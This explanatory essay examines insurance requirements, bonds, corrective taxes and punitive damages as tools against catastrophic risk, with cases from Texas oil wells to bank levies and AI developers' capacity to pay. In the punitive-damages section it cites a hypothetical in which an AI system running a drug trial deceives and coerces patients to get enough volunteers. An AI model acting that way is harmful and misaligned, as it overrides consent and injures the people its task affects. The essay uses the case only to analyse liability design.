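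Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but may be better or worse when they cannot. He adds that both requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm endangers only its own customers, who can consider the danger when deciding what to buy.

### Texas oil and gas wells

A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most firms could meet this requirement with a bond of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the companies that guarantee the bonds base premiums on a driller's finances and safety record.

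Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the Texas rule by comparing firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them. From March 2002, each firm had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply.

The share of firms leaving the industry each year rose from about 10% to about 16%. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left, up from 17% the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. The share stayed at 7% among the largest fifth. Production by the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and other operators took over many of their best wells.

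Environmental results also improved. Departing firms abandoned about 16 wells a month without sealing them before the rule, and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by about half when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

The figures for abandoned wells are the most convincing, because the drop came just as departing firms became subject to the rule. Boomhower measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, but no firm had to post a bond until nine months later. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, but other changes could also have contributed. The improvement came partly from better practices and partly from the departure of firms with bad records, and the rule seems to have contributed to both.

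### Bonds that do not cover the bill

The Texas bonds changed behaviour even though they were small. A $25,000 bond for ten wells provides $2,500 a well, while sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Having to pass a guarantor's checks and pay a premium was evidently enough of an obstacle to affect the weakest firms.

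But small bonds leave the public with most of the cost when a firm does fail. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had nearly 8,900 inactive wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) reports that the state's bill for sealing and cleaning up such wells has since reached a record $202 million. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states it studied, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well.

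Inflation can erode a bond requirement, as it did for wells on federal land. The minimum bond was $10,000 for a single lease from 1960 and $25,000 for all of a firm's leases in one state from 1951. By 2019 the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well, about 3% of the estimated $71,000 cost of restoring a site, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste. The government raised the minimums in 2024 but proposed returning to the old figures in 2026.

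Low bonds also make it profitable to sell an old well to a company that cannot afford to seal it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. In the years after wells changed hands, they produced about as much as similar wells that had not, but their owners were less likely to seal them. A bond large enough to pay for sealing would remove this incentive to sell, because the money would be available whoever owned the well.

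### Underground fuel tanks

A bond guarantor may look at a driller's record once a year. An insurer can affect safety more directly by adjusting its price to the equipment a customer uses, and petrol stations are a good test of this.

In 1988 American regulators required owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million of cover for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Many filling stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a serious leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that covered any station for a flat fee, typically about $100 a tank each year, with a fuel tax paying most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required owners to buy private insurance from July 1995.

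Private premiums depended heavily on the tank's age and construction. At one large insurer in 2004, the basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early could save a station about $3,300 in premiums and add roughly $2,700 in financing costs.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) tracked about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. The table shows how often sites reported leaks before and after Michigan's change.

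| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks declined everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Over eight years, that amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost around $400 million to clean up.

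About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan's stations were no more likely to close than its neighbours', but the ones that closed had leaked more often. Owners could have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors check the ground when a tank is removed and the penalty for concealing a leak was $11,000 a day.

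The size of the benefit is less certain. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites, and on that basis private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. Only one state made the change, so something else that happened in Michigan could also have reduced leaks. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

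The study compares private insurance with subsidised public cover at a flat price. It is strong evidence that prices should reflect risk, but it does not show how stations would have behaved without insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that the alternatives to insurance were weak because small stations could escape fines by going bankrupt and ignored safety rules that regulators could not enforce.

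### Oil spills and Deepwater Horizon

The required cover for a fuel tank was about eight times the average clean-up cost, but the amount required for offshore oil wells was tiny compared with the cost of the worst spills.

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 kept dollar limits on liability, but a company loses this protection if it was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. For an offshore well, the company had to pay the full cost of removing the oil but no more than $75 million for other damage. Companies also had to show that they could pay a required amount, which ranged from $35 million to $150 million depending mainly on the size of the worst spill the well could cause.

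In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP waived the $75 million limit on its liability, and in 2018 it put the total cost at about $65 billion, including fines. The law could have required cover for at most about 0.2% of that amount.

Victims got their money because BP was one of the world's largest companies. Its insurance would have covered little of the harm. BP relied on a *captive*, an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks, which paid at most $700 million per accident. A small company could have met the same legal requirement, drilled the same well and gone bankrupt, leaving nearly all the harm uncompensated.

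After the spill, some senators proposed raising the limit on damages to $10 billion. Opponents argued that smaller producers could not buy that much insurance, and the proposal failed. Regulators have since raised the limit, mainly to keep up with inflation, and it reached about $168 million in 2023.

The opponents' concern was reasonable, because insurers are reluctant to risk billions of dollars on one company. But the low limit let small producers keep drilling without making them any better able to pay for a large spill, so coastal businesses and taxpayers bore the risk. Shavell's analysis suggests that drilling is worthwhile only for wells whose value exceeds the full expected harm, and a low requirement doesn't screen out the others.

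### The case for and against insurers as regulators

If insurers can judge and reward safety, requiring insurance may do some of a regulator's work. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers often can. An insurer sees claims from thousands of customers and loses money if it misjudges their risk. It can charge careless customers more, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to cover them or inspect their premises. American car insurers also pay for crash tests that influence which cars people buy.

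In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they do so reliably. Trout summarises the sceptics' examples, in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate with each other, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

Competition explains some of these failures. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market spends $1 million on safety research that would cut the whole industry's claims by $5 million a year. Its own claims fall by only $500,000 a year, and it soon has to pass much of that saving on to customers because its rivals can use the research too. An insurer may also lose money on strict inspections if customers can move to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

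Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use cyber insurance as a warning in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Cyber insurers have struggled to learn which precautions work, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. They have relied heavily on questionnaires that customers fill in about themselves. After a breach, lawyers often direct the investigation to keep its findings confidential in court, which makes it harder for insurers to learn what went wrong.

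Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. Many began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and backups that attackers could not reach. This partly supports Ben-Shahar and Logue. But it also suggests that insurers may need several years of heavy losses before they demand better precautions, and they may not have that chance to learn before a catastrophe.

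### When insurance reduces harm on balance

In a December 2025 article, Trout tries to replace this exchange of examples with a general framework. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although Trout states that the company did not fund the research.

Trout starts by asking how far firms already fall short of the right level of care. The causes include being judgment-proof, pressure to beat rivals to market, the hope of a government rescue, and overconfident managers. Insurance has the most room to improve care in large accidents that hurt outsiders, and little room where customers can see the danger and punish a careless firm themselves.

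Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. According to Trout, whether they do depends on who the customers are, how predictable the risk is, what kind of insurer covers it, and how insurers compete.

In the plant example, this balance depends heavily on the firm's wealth. Suppose the firm is fully insured, but the insurer observes care imperfectly, so the premium falls by only 5% of any reduction in expected claims. The firm then acts as if it had 5% of the $10 billion harm at stake, or $500 million, which is exactly what it would stand to lose without insurance. Insurance would therefore make this firm safer if the premium fell by more than 5% of the reduction. For a firm with $5 billion, the premium would have to fall by more than half of the reduction, and for a firm that could pay in full, insurance could only weaken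 the incentive to take care.

Fuel tanks met these criteria well. Their owners could rarely pay for a bad leak, and an insurer could judge most of the risk from a tank's age and construction. Cyber risk has been harder to insure because a customer's defences are less visible and the threat changes quickly.

Catastrophic risks leave the most room for improvement, because firms can pay for so little of the harm, but insurers have the least experience with them. Michigan's sites had more than six leaks per 100 each year before the change, so an insurer could soon learn which tanks failed. The plant in the example has a 0.2% yearly chance of an accident, so an insurer covering 100 such plants would wait five years on average for one accident, and an insurer covering only one plant would wait 500. Such insurers would have to set premiums from inspections, engineering studies and near misses.

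Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks, preferably met through one specialised insurer that the firms own jointly. A single insurer would keep the benefits of its safety research, and customers could not leave it for a more lenient rival. Trout would also bar firms from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer, like BP's, because a firm that insures itself has no outsider checking its work. A jointly owned insurer avoids that problem only if its members are willing to be strict with one another. American nuclear operators became strict in this way after Three Mile Island, under a regulator that could close their plants.

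## Charging for risk before harm occurs

A government can charge a firm directly for imposing a risk, without involving an insurer. Like an insurance premium, this *ex ante charge* is due whether or not harm follows. Economists often call it a corrective or *Pigouvian* tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou.

Shavell notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) that an injurer can often pay a tax based on expected harm even when it could not pay for the actual harm. The $500 million firm from the earlier examples could not cover a $10 billion accident. But if the yearly chance of that accident is 0.01%, the expected harm is $1 million a year, which the firm can easily afford.

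### The right charge

The firm stands to lose its assets, y, in an accident, so it already bears p(x)y of the expected harm. The charge needs to cover only the rest:

p(x)(h − y)

The firm's total cost is then its spending on care, its expected liability and the charge:

x + p(x)y + p(x)(h − y) = x + p(x)h

This equals the cost to society, so the firm takes the efficient level of care and runs the plant only if it is worth its full cost. For the $500 million firm, the charge is the same as the risk-based fee for a government backstop. It is $950,000 a year at the efficient level of care and $19 million at the firm's usual level, so spending another $3 million on care saves the firm about $18 million in charges.

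The table shows how the firm would respond to this charge and to several mistaken ones. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Charge | Care chosen | Yearly chance of an accident | Charge paid | Care plus expected harm | Firm runs the plant if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.2% | 0 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Flat fee | 1.6 | 0.2% | 19 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| A tenth of the right charge | 2.7 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
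| The right charge | 4.6 | 0.01% | 0.95 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Ten times the right charge | 6.9 | 0.001% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

A flat fee corrects only the decision whether to run the plant, because nothing the firm does changes the fee.

A charge ten times too low still cuts the chance of an accident from 0.2% to about 0.07% and removes three quarters of the avoidable cost. A charge ten times too high makes the firm spend too much on safety and closes some plants that are worth running. In this example, though, it does less damage than a charge ten times too low.

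These errors are tolerable because the charge still falls in proportion to any reduction in the plant's risk. A government setting a charge therefore needs to know which precautions reduce the risk and by how much, even if it is unsure how large the overall risk is.

### What a tax can measure

Shavell doubts that taxes can usually be adjusted for the precautions a company takes. A government can easily count the barrels of oil a tanker carries, but it is harder to adjust the tax for the strength of the hull, the training of the crew, or whether a pilot boat guides the ship into port. A tax per barrel would lead companies to ship the right amount of oil, given how dangerous their tankers were, but would not make the tankers safer.

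A uniform tax also charges ships the same amount even when their risks differ. Suppose one tanker's expected harm is $10,000 a voyage and another's is $30,000, and both pay $20,000. Leaving liability aside, the safer tanker's owner will give up some voyages that were worth making, and the more dangerous tanker's owner will go ahead with some that were not.

Shavell concludes that liability should apply in full and that a tax should only make up for what liability misses. In his model, liability falls short because victims do not always sue. The same reasoning applies when the injurer cannot pay. If a flat tax replaced liability, the firm in the example would spend nothing on care, and the chance of an accident would rise to 1% a year.

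This helps explain why governments tax pollution more often than accidents. A tonne of a pollutant often does much the same harm whoever releases it, and victims would struggle to prove whose emissions harmed them. Shavell's companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, adds that liability has lower administrative costs because courts act only when harm occurs. The law professor Gabriel Weil draws the same contrast between carbon dioxide and AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would not reward the more careful developer.

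The risk from a plant that could cause a catastrophe depends on how its owner runs it, so such plants are more like tankers than carbon dioxide. But Shavell's preferred remedy, full liability, is weak against owners who cannot pay. A useful tax on these plants would have to be based on inspections.

### Suing over a risk

Courts could also make firms pay for risk by letting people sue as soon as someone endangers them. Landes and Posner (1984) considered the economics of this approach in *Tort Law as a Regulatory Regime for Catastrophic Personal Injuries*. In 1990, the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder defended liability for risk on grounds of fairness. On this view, two people who behave equally recklessly have done equal wrong, even if only one is unlucky enough to hurt somebody.

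Suppose a million people live near the $500 million firm's plant. At the firm's usual level of care, the expected harm is $20 million a year, so each neighbour could claim $20. The firm could pay this, and taking more care would reduce the amount. A neighbour who accepted the money would have to give up the right to sue after an accident; otherwise the firm would pay twice for the same harm. Each neighbour could in principle spend the $20 on insurance.

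American courts have mostly refused claims for the risk of future harm. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), more than 300 residents of a New Jersey town had drunk well water polluted by a landfill. The state's supreme court would not award damages for their increased risk of cancer, which their experts had not quantified, but it made the town pay for regular medical check-ups. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by a railway worker who had inhaled asbestos dust and feared cancer but had no symptoms. In 2021 it held that a risk of future harm is not by itself enough for a damages claim in federal court.

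Courts have practical reasons for resisting awards of damages for risk alone. Almost everyone has been exposed to something dangerous, and most of them never become ill. Paying all of them could use up money that the sick will need later, as happened with early claims on the Manville asbestos trust. Proving the size of a small risk would also cost far more than $20 per person. A tax avoids both problems, because one agency assesses the risk once and collects a single payment.

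Another approach penalizes the risky act itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to build advanced AI, proposes that a developer set aside capital before releasing a system and forfeit it if the system is unsafe, for example if it lacks independent safety certification, even if no harm follows. In the study's model, developers facing a larger penalty wait for a more valuable prize before deploying. A court could apply this rule without estimating a probability, but only if the certifier could tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

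### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2012 scientists published experiments that had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance. Critics feared that an accident or misuse could start a pandemic. The American government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The firm estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words.

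In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed that an independent assessor estimate the expected damage from a project and that this sum be added to the project's cost. Scientists on a grant panel would then compare the project's merits with its full cost, just as they already take the cost of equipment and salaries into account.

Suppose a project costs $500,000 a year and has a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the panel would treat it as a $1.5 million project. If the researchers could answer the same question using a weakened strain with a hundredth of the risk, the charge would fall to $10,000, and they would have a strong reason to use it.

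Under the proposal, either the law makes laboratories strictly liable and requires them to buy insurance, or a public body sets and collects the charge. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) see insurers' profit motive as a protection against political pressure. But they concede that a pandemic could cost more than any reinsurer could pay, so the law might have to cap laboratories' liability.

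A cap on liability would remove most of the price signal. If the laboratory in the example were liable for at most $10 billion, the fair premium would be $1,000 a year instead of $1 million. A public charge could still reflect the whole $10 trillion, because nobody has to promise to pay that sum. It could also cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon Scientific considered at least as serious a risk as accidents. Liability might miss such misuse, because a court might never establish which laboratory's published work had helped a terrorist.

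Farquhar and colleagues would increase research budgets to offset the charge, so that total research did not fall but riskier projects still cost more than safer ones. They argue that the public already subsidises risky laboratories by bearing the cost of their accidents. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at the Pirbright laboratory site in England. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost.

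In December 2017, the American government instead ended the funding pause and introduced reviews of individual projects, but it did not charge for the risk that remained after approval.

### Charges on banks

Regulators have more experience charging banks for risk than charging laboratories. From the 1930s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees American bank deposits, charged all banks the same rate, so a reckless bank paid no more per dollar of deposits than a cautious one. After many banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress required the FDIC to base premiums on risk, which it began doing in 1993.

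Political pressure soon weakened the new system. From 1996 the law stopped the FDIC from charging the best-rated banks as long as its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. For about a decade, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. Stopping the charge when the fund is full makes sense if its only purpose is to collect money for future failures, but not if it is supposed to discourage risk, since a full fund doesn't make a bank's lending any safer.

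Deposit insurance premiums mainly reflect what one bank's failure would cost the insurer. In *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), Viral Acharya and three co-authors proposed a tax that would also reflect harm to the rest of the economy. A bank that fails alone does limited damage because healthy rivals can take over its business. If it runs short of capital when other banks are also short, nobody can replace its lending. The tax would include a charge equal to the chance of a crisis, multiplied by the bank's expected shortfall in a crisis and by the cost to the economy of each missing dollar. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 2% and each missing dollar costs the economy one dollar, a bank expected to be $5 billion short in a crisis would pay a charge of $100 million a year.

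Acharya and his co-authors estimated these shortfalls partly from how far each bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days. Their measure, calculated from data before the 2007 crisis, helped predict which firms would lose the most during it. Regulators of industrial plants have no comparable daily data, because the share price of a plant's owner reveals little about the condition of the plant's valves.

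After the 2008 financial crisis, several European countries taxed banks' borrowing. Michael Devereux, Niels Johannesen and John Vella found in *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (2019) that the affected banks borrowed less but bought riskier assets. For banks with little capital, which most needed to become safer, the riskier assets cancelled the benefit of borrowing less. A charge on one visible source of risk can thus push a firm towards another.

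### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the charge in court after a smaller accident. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives and coerces patients. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is modest, but it suggests that the developer released a system that might have done far worse. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

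Suppose a project has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose also that the only sign of this danger is a smaller accident, which has a 1-in-100 yearly chance. For the developer to expect to pay $100 million a year, punitive damages must be $10 billion per accident.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one victim's share, S:

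S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, here $100 million. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is its average across all payable injuries. Because of the last fraction, more of the money goes to accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe.

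If the smaller accident does $50 million of harm, C_T is 1% of that, or $500,000 a year. The victims' combined losses are 100 times C_T, so if the last fraction is 1, their punitive damages come to 100 times N, or $10 billion. Weil suggests that juries could estimate C_T from the harm a system has actually done. That works only if a smaller accident is almost certain to happen. In this example, it would set C_T at $50 million and reduce the award to $100 million. That averages $1 million a year, a hundredth of what is needed.

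Many developers could not pay $10 billion. A developer with only $500 million would expect to lose at most $5 million a year, a twentieth of the expected harm. Punitive damages would give that firm the full incentive to prevent the harm only if the smaller accidents happened about once every five years. Weil would also require insurance, but told AXRP that policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, and some American jurisdictions forbid insurance against punitive damages.

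The law would have to change too. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be lawful. The award in this example is 200 times the compensation. Weil does not expect judges to abandon these rules. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a law that gave companies advance notice might also satisfy the Constitution.

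Trout objects that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might find it less risky to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil replies that juries can make large errors as long as they are right on average. This reply works if the developer can pay any award. But suppose the right award is $1 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $1.8 billion. A developer with $1 billion would pay an average of only $600 million, because it could not pay the larger award in full.

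Developers might also prevent the small accidents that reveal a danger without reducing the danger. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes giving heavy weight to the fraction E_P / E_A. That would reduce the reward for superficial fixes, but a developer that prevented every smaller accident would still pay nothing. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents. An annual charge would cost the developer in this example $100 million a year whether or not smaller accidents occurred.

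### Who estimates the probability

Every version of the charge requires estimating a probability that can't yet be learned from experience. Estimates of the subsidy to American nuclear power ranged from $15,000 to $22 million per reactor a year, even after decades of study. In the plant example, a charge set a thousand times too low would leave the chance of an accident at almost 0.2%.

Each firm would have a strong interest in a low estimate. Farquhar and colleagues expect lobbying to work better against a public assessor than against an insurer, because the assessor must rely on judgement and does not lose money by guessing too low. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, likewise count measurement, political capture and the danger that taxed activity will move elsewhere among the main weaknesses of taxes on AI. They also see an advantage in taxes, because governments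 already know how to collect them and audit the firms that pay.

Developers would also have an incentive to lie when answering Trout's proposed survey on AI risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Most of the other respondents would be independent, and the government would heavily fine anyone who colluded. These rules would reduce the incentive to lie, but independent experts would still lack information that only developers have.

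Charging for risk can also discourage the reporting of *near misses*, incidents that could have become accidents. If reporting a leak raises next year's charge, a laboratory may keep quiet. Farquhar and colleagues suggest leaving recent incidents out of the calculation or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. This protects reporting, but charges then fail to reflect some of the best evidence about disasters that have never happened. Severe penalties for concealing an incident might work better, at least where inspectors have a good chance of finding out.

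At the efficient level of care, more than 99% of plants like the one in the example would run for forty years without an accident, and each would pay $38 million in charges. Some people will think it unfair to charge firms that never harm anyone, but every plant's neighbours would bear the risk throughout, whether or not it eventually had an accident. Drivers who never crash also pay for insurance. A stronger complaint is that the charge may do nothing for victims. At $950,000 a year, collecting $9.5 billion would take ten thousand years, so the government would still need to borrow after an accident if it wanted to compensate them.

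### Safety rules and bans

A government that can judge precautions well enough to price them can often require them instead. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought activities with serious health or environmental hazards should usually face direct limits.

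*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analysed a regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones and so sets one standard for all. If firms have very little to lose, the regulator should rely on the standard alone, because liability would not make any of them exceed it. If they have more to lose, the best policy combines the standard with liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

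When owners can pay for only a small part of the harm they might cause, even a crude safety rule is far better than relying on liability. Suppose half of all plants could do $2 billion of harm, half could do $18 billion, and every owner has $500 million. Under liability alone, care and expected harm would cost an average of $21.6 million a year per plant. If the regulator required every owner to spend $4.6 million a year on care, the average would fall to $5.6 million. Setting the right standard for each plant would lower it only slightly more, to $5.1 million.

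This example assumes that the regulator knows what the owners should do. Weil doubts that regulators know this for advanced AI, and argues that writing safety rules takes more knowledge than estimating damages, because the regulator must understand both how large the risk is and how to reduce it. A charge can let the firm choose the method, provided that the assessor recognises a safer method when the firm adopts one.

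A charge can also correct the activity level, which safety rules and negligence rules generally do not. If an owner must already spend $4.6 million on care, adding the $950,000 charge leads the owner to close any plant worth less than the $5.6 million it costs society.

For the most dangerous projects, a correct charge would amount to a ban. At the official value of a statistical life, the charge for a project with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing every American would be $4.7 trillion a year, which no company could pay. But if assessors underestimated the chance as 1 in 10 million, the charge would be about $470 million, which a rich company might pay. Assessors can correct many errors as accidents accumulate, but they might discover this one only after the catastrophe. This is a strong reason to ban such a project until there is good evidence that it is safe, even though the ban might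 delay something harmless and valuable.

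## Developers of advanced AI: ability to pay and to insure

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public for the first time. American companies must disclose their risks to investors in this form. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

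Companies tend to list every conceivable danger in an IPO filing to protect themselves from investors who might later claim to have been misled. Anthropic's warning about a worst-case AI disaster is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some of other parties' losses, with no upper limit.

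### Who could pay $20 billion?

Trout tested whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most liability cover Trout thinks any company can buy. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral, then valued at about $6 billion, would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might have needed to raise more money from investors just after a disaster.

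Anthropic could now easily pay the $20 billion award in Trout's test. Trout valued the company at about $60 billion, but its share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), adding to the $122 billion Anthropic already held in cash and short-term investments (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). The total is about $200 billion, ten times the award.

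But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover that much, and an AI disaster could do far more harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion in damage, and Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's $200 billion would cover the damage from a disaster like Katrina, but only an eightieth of the cost of one like Covid-19.

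### Market value and what victims could collect

A high market value does more for deterrence than for compensation. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders could lose its entire $1.5 trillion market value, about an eleventh of the cost of Covid-19. In the plant formula given earlier, owners who stood to lose an eleventh of the harm had accidents eleven times as often as they should. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI, but the shortfall in deterrence would be much smaller than for a firm with only its cash to lose.

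The most victims could collect is far less than $1.5 trillion, because most of that value is expected future profit. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in those six months, so it probably owns little physical property that victims could sell. Its staff could leave for competitors, and the model that caused the disaster might be worthless.

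A developer would still have its cash after a disaster, but victims might have to share it with other creditors. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which it cannot cancel. If Anthropic stopped operating, its suppliers could claim up to $441 billion in bankruptcy, though probably less, because they could rent the capacity to someone else. The table assumes that Anthropic has $200 billion left and that victims and suppliers rank equally.

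| Suppliers' claims | Victims collect if damages are $20 billion | Victims collect if damages are $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| $220 billion | $16.7 billion | $164 billion |
| $441 billion | $8.7 billion | $139 billion |

So if the disaster also ended the business, Anthropic might fail to pay even the $20 billion. The exact figures are uncertain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion on hand before the share sale and about $800 billion of computing commitments.

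Diversified companies are better able to pay damages. If an AI disaster destroyed demand for Google's models, its parent company, Alphabet, would still earn money from search advertising and YouTube. Victims could collect from those businesses, and the prospect of losing them gives Alphabet more reason to be careful. xAI has moved towards this group by becoming part of the rocket company SpaceX.

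Making shareholders liable for more than their investment would be an awkward remedy at Anthropic. A company controlled by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Neither the special share nor the trust's own share carries any right to profits. Liability in proportion to economic stake would therefore fall largely on investors with little control, although the founders also own ordinary shares.

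### What insurers cover

Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most AI losses that have occurred so far, according to Trout. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. For example, if a company's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the company's professional liability policy may pay.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation arising from generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many policies contain them. Some insurers have also written broader exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat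 from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that insurers normally help spread safer practices, an influence they give up when they exclude AI.

Most policies already exclude catastrophes on other grounds, so AI exclusions matter less for them. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, whether or not AI was the cause. These policies also cap the payout for a single claim.

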